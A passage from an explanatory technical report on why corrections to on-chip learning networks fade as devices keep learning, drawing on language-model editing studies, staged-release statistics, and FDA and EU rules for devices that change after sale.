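2. Turn learning off, run the stored inputs through the old network and save its answers outside both slots.
3. Restart with the new image and teach a new last layer from the saved answers.
4. Test the new layer for the fault and for the owner's words, then mark the image as "OK."

As with any trial start, the unit must keep the old learned layer unchanged until step 4. If the power fails before then, the saved answers survive, and a second attempt can start at step 3 once the new image is back in place.

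A small network may still be unable to learn from a larger one. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, a student network of a common design with about 1,200 parameters gained nothing from any teacher. Another with about 1,800 parameters, whose design builds in some of the physics, improved with every teacher. A developer should therefore test the transfer on a network of the product's size and design, because success on a phone is weak evidence that a few kilobytes of weights can hold the same preferences.

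## Whether a fix survives further learning

A unit that passes its self-test marks the new image "OK" and resumes learning. If the fix changed weights that the unit can still adjust as it learns, later inputs can undo it. Checking the update's digest won't detect this, because the file was correct when it arrived.

### How a corrected weight moves back

Suppose a synapse shipped with a weight of 0.60. The neuron from the earlier examples, which has a threshold of 1 and a leak of 0.9, then fires on the second spike in a row. It should fire on the third, so the developer sends a fix that sets the weight to 0.45.

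The unit uses a form of STDP in which strengthening adds a fixed amount and weakening removes a share of the current weight. Stubenrauch, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning*, analyze a rule of this kind. Large weights lose more than they gain and small ones gain more than they lose, so each weight tends toward a resting value. If a strengthening pair of spikes adds 0.012, a weakening pair removes 2%, and the unit's surroundings produce both equally often, one round of each changes the weight by

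Δw = 0.012 − 0.02w

The weight does not change at 0.60, the faulty value. Starting from 0.45, it rises by 0.003 in the first round, and after n rounds it is 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.98ⁿ.

| Rounds after the fix | Weight | Neuron's total after two spikes | Neuron fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.855 | Third spike |
| 12 | 0.482 | 0.916 | Third spike |
| 24 | 0.508 | 0.965 | Third spike |
| 36 | 0.528 | 1.002 | Second spike |

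The fault is back after 36 rounds because the fix changed the weight but not the rule or the inputs that set its resting value. The formula covers only the effect of average firing rates. The synapse also helps cause some of the output spikes, and Stubenrauch and colleagues show that the timing of those spikes matters more for larger weights.

Under the STDP formula in the first section, the size of a change does not depend on the weight, so equal numbers of opposite pairs would cancel and leave the weight at 0.45. *Memory Retention and Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Billings and van Rossum, 2009) compared the two kinds of rule in model neurons and found that weights lasted for much less time under the weight-dependent one. On a chip with a weight-dependent rule, the developer could lower the fixed step from 0.012 to 0.009, which moves the resting value to 0.45. But this also moves the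 resting value of every other synapse that uses the same constant.

### Edited language models after more training

Most tests of whether a correction survives further training use language models. Researchers edit a model to change a fact, train it on something else, then ask about the fact again. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) covers 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. Two of the editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, change a few layers that seem to hold the fact. AlphaEdit also tries to avoid changes that would affect other knowledge.

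The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits on a question-answering test, before and after training on unrelated commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before training | After training an adapter | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
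| Llama2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Training all the weights hardly affected GPT-J's edits but removed most of Llama2's, so a survival rate from one network does little to predict the rate in another. The percentages are also only a rough guide. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, the paper reports that 25.3% of the working edits failed after adapter training, but the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would require at least 44% of them to fail.

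The adapter results matter most for a device like the resistive chip described earlier, because the adapters have the same W + BA form. Training them leaves W unchanged, including the edited weights, yet Llama2 lost nearly half of its AlphaEdit success. A fix in the base model can therefore stop working even when the corrected weights are unchanged and the base model's digest still matches.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well a model retains edits and facts it already knew when it is trained further. They removed text related to the edits or those facts from the later training data, so that it could not contradict an edit or reinforce an old fact. After they trained Llama3-8B to follow instructions, it kept 37.4% of the edits made with ROME, which changes one layer. It kept 63.4% of those made by ordinary training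 of one layer and 81.5% of those made with MALMEN, in which a second network calculates the weight changes. The model still knew about 82% of the original facts, and the editing itself caused most of the loss.

Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer than edits because the model learned them from many phrasings, while an edit often relies on one. If that is right, a developer who teaches a fix by example should vary the examples. Cheng and colleagues found that edits that later failed had changed the network's internal signals less than edits that survived, so a correction that only just works may be more likely to fail later.

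A model that loses an edit does not always return to its old answer. In one example, Wen and Zhang edited a model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two training passes through unrelated text, its most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, and neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft" was in the top three. Similarly, a door camera that has been fixed to stop mistaking the neighbor for its owner could later start mistaking him for the owner's brother, and a test for only the original mistake would miss this.

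A fix may leave the old answer in the network. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask over part of an edited model recovered the original fact for more than 80% of the edits used to train the mask and 70% of edits it was not trained on. The edits were made with ROME and MEMIT, which seem to redirect the model's attention rather than erase the original fact.

### Which layers matter

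The two studies disagree about whether freezing the corrected layer protects a fix. Wen and Zhang edited one fact at a time in the first of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. When they later trained only the layers after the 40th, the edits lasted as well as the original facts. In another test, they edited layer 10 and then trained five consecutive layers at a time. The edits survived worst when those five layers were centered on layer 10.

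Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama2. When they then trained only the edited layers, 57.8% of the edits still worked, compared with 60.3% when they trained only the other layers. They report 90.6% after training every layer, and conclude that training part of the network erases more edits than training all of it. This comparison is doubtful because their all-layer figures for 100 and 1,000 edits are identical to those they list elsewhere for GPT2-XL, and their main results for Llama2 with 1,000 edits range from 48.6% to 56.9%.

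Even without that comparison, about 40% of the edits failed although the edited layers had not changed. One likely reason the results differ is the number of edits. Wen and Zhang protected a single change in one layer, while Cheng and colleagues protected a thousand across several layers, all of which relied on signals from or to layers that were still learning. Freezing may therefore work better for one small fix than for a large batch.

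### Forgetting in spiking networks

Spiking networks show the same weakness when they learn classes one after another. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) trained networks on some of the ten handwritten digits and then on the rest. In the second stage, the networks saw the earlier digits only as noisy copies of one average image per digit. A densely connected network forgot the earlier digits, and its accuracy fell to 20–30%. A network with a separate group of neurons for each digit stayed at 80–90% when the researchers froze the groups for the earlier digits.

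Separate groups alone did not protect the earlier digits. When the network learned nine digits and then the tenth without freezing, accuracy on the first nine fell to about 40%. When the researchers added digits one at a time, the frozen version ended at 54% according to the text and about 40% according to a figure caption, compared with about 10% for the dense network. The frozen weights had not changed, so the loss must have had another cause, perhaps new groups outscoring the old ones, as new words did on Akida.

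Bazhenov and colleagues trained these networks in conventional form and then converted them to spiking networks, so their results are evidence about network structure rather than on-chip learning.

Minhas, Putra and colleagues (2025), in *Replay4NCL*, directly trained a four-layer spiking network, though on a GPU rather than a neuromorphic chip. The network learned 19 classes of spoken digits, then learned a 20th while retraining on stored examples of the first 19. Its best accuracy on the old classes was 90.4%, compared with 86.2% for an earlier replay method. But it recognized the new class only 67.2% of the time when the researchers froze most of the network, compared with 100% when they froze fewer layers.

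### Stopping or slowing the learning

Switching learning off, as Akida's software allows, preserves a fix exactly on a digital chip. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much the unit's surroundings change. For the sensors under the railway viaduct, it would have been about 1.4 points over seven months. It is much larger for a door camera that can't learn a new resident's face. On an analog chip, the fix can still fade with learning off, because the circuits drift.

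Freezing only the corrected weights lets the rest of the network adapt, but the frozen weights can no longer adapt to the owner or compensate for drift. Wen and Zhang add that freezing slows later training and that, after enough edits, no free layers remain. A unit could instead protect parts of the network. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (2026) estimates which parts matter from the intervals between spikes, using only counters and simple arithmetic that a chip can do itself. It reports little or no forgetting on four benchmarks. However, a correction for a rare input may produce few spikes, so the developer should mark its weights for protection.

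Lowering plasticity delays the problem. In the worked example, making every update a tenth as large extends the 36 rounds to about 355, but the unit also takes ten times as long to learn anything new. Minhas and colleagues cut their learning rate by a factor of 100 in the second stage and also used replay.

Akida's settings have a similar trade-off. The default decay setting is 0.25, but BrainChip does not specify whether each learning step subtracts 0.25 from a neuron's plasticity or removes a quarter of what is left. Plasticity would fall from 1 to the default minimum of 0.1 in four steps if 0.25 is subtracted each time, or in nine if a quarter is removed. Because that minimum is above zero, a neuron that reaches it can still change. The developer could lower the minimum, but the setting applies to the whole layer, so words that the owner adds would also become harder to correct later.

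If a fix replaces neurons and the 15 new "stop" neurons arrive with a plasticity of 1.0, they are easier to change than the settled neurons around them. The update should also set their plasticity to 0.1, if the format of the chip's learning memory allows it. Later examples of "stop" can then change them only slowly.

### Replaying the correction

Replay regularly feeds the unit a few examples of the corrected behavior while it keeps learning. In the worked example, each round raises the weight by about 0.003 when it is near 0.45, and one extra weakening pair lowers it by 0.009. Adding one pair every three rounds therefore holds the weight near 0.45. The unit can still adapt, but some of its updates now counteract what it learns from its sensors. If its surroundings have changed and the correction no longer suits them, replay still preserves it.

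The main drawback of replaying old examples is the storage they need. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses a fixed-size memory that holds equal numbers of examples from each class, and mixes some of them into every batch of new ones. If a unit has room for 60 examples, 20 classes get three each, but 30 classes get only two. Correction examples need reserved places, or new classes will gradually push them out.

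For the Akida keyword network, 20 correction examples stored as rows of 64 bits take 160 bytes, and they remain usable as long as the feature extractor stays the same. Time is not much of a problem either, since Putra, Wickramasinghe and Shafique (2025), in *Enabling Efficient Processing of Spiking Neural Networks with On-Chip Learning*, report that on-chip keyword learning on Akida took under 2 milliseconds. But a few examples may not represent a class well enough. Bazhenov and colleagues replayed average images, and this did not prevent forgetting in their dense network.

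### Testing again and sending the fix again

A unit can also let learning continue and check whether the fix still works. *ForgetBench* (2026) takes this approach with language models, retesting old edits after each new stage of editing to plot how they fade. For a fleet, it makes sense to schedule tests by the number of learning updates, because a busy unit may make more updates in a day than a quiet one makes in a month. The unit should turn learning off during each test so that the test inputs don't change the weights.

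A pass or fail result gives little warning of a later failure. In the worked example, the neuron passes at 24 rounds and fails at 36. If the unit also records the neuron's total after two spikes and raises an alarm at 0.95, the alarm goes off at round 24, while the neuron still passes. On Akida, the gap between the two highest class scores could be used in the same way.

A fix that contains the corrected values is simple to send again. The 15 Akida neurons are small enough for an offline unit to keep a copy in flash and restore them without a connection, though this erases whatever they have learned since. Resending a delta is riskier because part of the first correction may remain. At round 36 the weight is 0.528, so subtracting the original 0.15 again gives 0.378 instead of 0.45.

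Repeated edits can also damage the network when new weight changes are calculated each time. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such edits gradually disrupt the weight patterns that a language model's general abilities depend on, and that later edits work less well. Protecting those patterns helped even after 20,000 edits. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that most editing methods got worse on GPT2-XL as the number of edits rose from 100 to 5,000.

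A small device will receive far fewer fixes than that, but it may have to reapply the same one often. If the unit in the worked example resets the weight to 0.45 every 24 rounds, the neuron never fails, but the weight starts to climb again after each reset. Frequent restoration is a sign that the unit's inputs or learning rule still tend to produce the fault. The developer then has to change the rule, add replay or find out what the unit is sensing.

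## Testing a fix when every unit differs: the FDA's change-control plans and EU law

A developer has to judge whether a fix is safe before most of the fleet installs it. When devices keep learning after they ship, testing the fix on one laboratory unit provides little evidence of how it will affect the others, because the laboratory unit has the base model but none of what each of the others has learned.

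The first section described a neuron that fired only when a fix and learning combined. That neuron would pass such a test. The fix brings the neuron to 0.8 on the laboratory copy, below the threshold of 1, but it fires wrongly on any unit where learning has added more than 0.2. If 2% of units have learned that much, no test on the base model will show the problem, however many inputs the developer tries.

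Letting 20 laboratory units learn before testing the fix on them helps only a little. If the problem affects 2% of the real fleet, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 would have it, even if they varied as much as the fleet does. They would probably vary less, because they all learned in the same building.

With digital chips, the developer could ask owners for copies of their units' learned state. For the Akida keyword network, 300 copies of the last layer take about 1.3 MB, and the developer can try the fix on each copy before any unit installs it. To check the owners' own words, the developer would also need some of their recordings, which many owners won't want to share. On analog chips, the copied weights leave out the differences between circuits, so the final test has to run on the unit.

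### A small test set on the unit

A unit can test the fix during its trial start, before it marks the new image "OK." The test set should include examples of the fault, ordinary examples from the developer and examples of what the owner has taught the unit. For the keyword network, 20 examples of each kind take 480 bytes when stored as 64-bit rows. If the fix changes the feature extractor, the unit needs the examples as grids instead, which take 29,400 bytes.

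Testing on the owner's examples can reveal negative flips, which are right answers that an update makes wrong. Suppose the unit has 20 examples that the old network got right, and it rejects the fix if two or more become wrong. If the fix breaks 30% of the right answers on that unit, the unit has under a 1% chance of accepting it. If the fix breaks 10% of them, the chance is 39%. A test this small catches serious damage but often misses moderate damage.

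It also rejects some good fixes. If a fix breaks only 1% of right answers, 1.7% of units will reject it. In a fleet of 100,000, 1,700 units would therefore keep the original fault. A larger test set reduces both kinds of error, but only if the examples are really different. Twenty noisy versions of one recording test much less than 20 recordings from different days.

The developer also has to allow for mislabeled examples. If the door camera has saved the neighbor's pictures under the owner's name, it will count the corrected answer as an error and reject the fix.

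### Releasing the fix in stages

In a staged release, the developer sends the fix to a small group of devices, waits for the results and then sends it to larger groups. This limits the damage from a bad fix and lets the developer estimate how often the fix fails. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a unit that restarts repeatedly or stops recognizing one of its owner's words.

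If a fix fails on a share p of the fleet, the chance that n randomly chosen units all work is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fix fails on 1% of units, the chance that all 300 units in a test pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A fix with a higher failure rate would pass even less often. So if all 300 pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a test of n units with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

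| Units tested, all without failure | Limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures still possible in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even if none of the 300 fail, many units in a large fleet could, so each unit needs its own test and a way to roll back the fix.

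The calculation is valid only if the developer chooses the units at random. The server could compute a digest from each unit's serial number and the release number, then choose the 300 units with the lowest digests. Including the release number gives a different group each time. If the same units always went first, their update history would come to differ from the rest of the fleet's.

### Units that connect rarely

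The first 300 units to download the fix may not represent the rest, because they connect often and may have learned different things from units that rarely do. For example, a pump sensor at the edge of radio range may also be in a colder place, have missed several releases and have learned for longer since its last fix.

Suppose 70,000 units connect every day and 30,000 connect about once a month. The fix works on every unit in the first group but fails on 5% of the second, or 1,500 units. The first 300 downloads all come from the first group and show no failures. Enlarging the sample to the first 3,000 wouldn't reveal the failures, because those downloads would also come from the first group.

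A random sample of 300 would contain about 210 units that connect often and 90 that connect rarely. The chance that all 300 work is only about 1%, so the developer would almost certainly discover the problem once the 90 had reported. After the first week, though, the 210 would have reported success and the 90 would have reported nothing. If the developer went ahead on those results, the random sample would be no better than the first 300 downloads.

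Even if all 300 units report success, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the whole fleet, not for each group. Success on the 90 units that rarely connect shows only that the failure rate in their group is below about 3.3%. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer has to test 300 units from that group.

A unit should save its test result in flash and send it at the next connection. It should also report when it has finished downloading the fix, before it restarts. Otherwise the developer can't tell a unit that never received the fix from one that received it and stopped working. If 280 of the 300 units report success and 20 send nothing, the share of failures in the sample could be anywhere from 0 to 6.7%. The developer can compare this sample with a second random group that does not get the fix. If about 20 of those units also send nothing, the fix is probably not the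 cause.

A fix can fade as the unit learns, so the unit should also save the results of the repeat tests described in the previous section and include them in its next report.

If failures appear, the developer can stop offering the fix, but an offline unit may already have downloaded it. An expiration time in the manifest limits how long such a unit can install it. The developer can also require each unit to check with the server just before installing, but this delays the fix for every unit that is out of range.

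### The FDA's plans for future changes

Medical devices raise the same testing problem with higher stakes. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law from December 2022 lets the agency approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan doesn't need a new application for each change.

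The FDA published its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current version, which has the same title (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the current version keeps these parts and still covers both fleet-wide changes and changes for one site or patient.

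In the 2024 text, the FDA calls a change global if the manufacturer makes it the same way on every device, and local if it differs by hospital or patient. For a local change, the plan should explain which local conditions justify it. It should also give the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition at individual sites, tests it against patient outcomes, and installs the update only at the sites where it applies. The plan describes all this, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application. In a second version, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the accepted method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application even though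 the plan includes the change itself.

In this example the manufacturer makes each local version and can test it before release, but on-chip learning produces versions the manufacturer has never seen. The FDA includes such automatic changes in the guidance but says they are more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them and discuss them with the agency early. There was little practical experience to draw on because, according to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the market in December 2024 were all "locked," meaning their algorithms could not change in use.

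Limits on learned values make testing easier if a device learns only a few of them. If a heart monitor can learn an alarm threshold between 110 and 140 beats per minute, for example, the developer can test a fix at both limits and at several points between them. With 20 learned values, testing every combination of upper and lower limits takes 2²⁰ tests, or about a million, and the worst combination may still lie between those limits. For a whole layer of weights, the developer has to rely on samples and on tests run in the unit itself.

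### What the FDA asks about testing and reversal

The FDA wants the manufacturer to set the pass criteria in advance and to compare the changed device with both the original version and the last modified one. The change-control plan should cover each change alone and all of them together. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not install the change, unless the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

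For a unit that learns, the last modified version is the one running just before the fix, so it differs on every unit. A laboratory can compare the shipped versions, but comparing a unit's own state before and after the fix has to happen on the unit itself. The guidance does not explain how to make that comparison across a whole fleet.

An average over the fleet would not be enough, because it can hide a large drop on one unit. If a fix raises a heart monitor's detection rate from 95% to 96% on 99 units out of 100 but lowers it to 50% on the last one, the average still rises to about 95.5%. The FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate high-risk groups of patients separately, and a developer could do the same for units with unusual learned states. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will determine the sample size, and the calculation for the 300 units would go in that answer.

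The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after an update, and it accepts that the methods may differ between global and local changes. Among other things, it asks how the manufacturer will track harmful events for each update and notice if performance declines for one group of patients. For devices that learn, a report of a problem should therefore identify the learned state as well as the software version, for example by a checkpoint number.

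The 2024 text contains one question about reversal, which is whether there will be criteria or a plan for resetting devices to a previous version. The question does not distinguish between a device's software and what the device has learned. For a device that learns, a developer would have to say which of the two a rollback restores, what triggers it, and how much of the device's learning the patient would lose.

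A plan also can't cover every fault. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to repair whatever goes wrong would probably not qualify. A plan to replace the neurons for an existing class, and to accept the result only if it passes specified tests, has a better chance. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, even if it is urgent. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

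Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how to adopt them.

### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

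The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* applies this exception to a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out." A change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, should lead to a new assessment.

Ordinary on-chip learning fits the exception if the provider has described it and the assessment covered it. It is less clear whether a fix from the developer fits. A planned correction to the last layer could qualify in the same way, while an unplanned replacement of the feature extractor might count as a new architecture. Neither passage gives a rule for rollback or specifies in how much detail a provider must describe learning whose results it can't predict. A provider could describe the learning rule, the limits on the weights and the tests a unit must pass, but it is uncertain whether an assessor would accept this.

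These high-risk duties do not apply yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, including many connected devices that are not high-risk AI. It has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Wikiwand's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

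Manufacturers will have to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay, including by providing security updates," as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). Sorena's *Security Updates vs Functionality Updates* adds that manufacturers need a secure way to distribute these updates, automatically where applicable, and must send users the relevant information and any action to take.

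This duty conflicts with a staged release that waits a month for units that rarely connect. The conflict is smaller if the security fix changes only the host code, because the network then gives the same answers as before and the developer has less to learn from a long trial. A fix that changes weights justifies the wait, but the developer may be able to reduce the risk in the meantime. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* cites European Commission guidance that accepts workarounds and configuration changes as remedies, depending on the risk. For instance, if attackers can teach a device false examples, the developer could turn learning off until a proper fix is ready.

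The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. This matters more on a device that learns, because if the developer combines a security fix with a new feature extractor, owners have to choose between an insecure device and one that may no longer recognize what they taught it. Separate updates avoid this choice, but a developer who keeps the host code and base model in one image would need to build a second image with the new code and the old model.

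Supporting both images indefinitely would be expensive. According to a recital that Prighter reproduces, manufacturers should be able to limit minor updates to the latest version of a software product that has not been substantially modified. But if the hardware can't run the latest operating system, as with an old smartphone, they should continue to provide security updates for the latest version it can run. The recital does not cover a unit whose hardware could run the new version but whose learned state no longer fits it.
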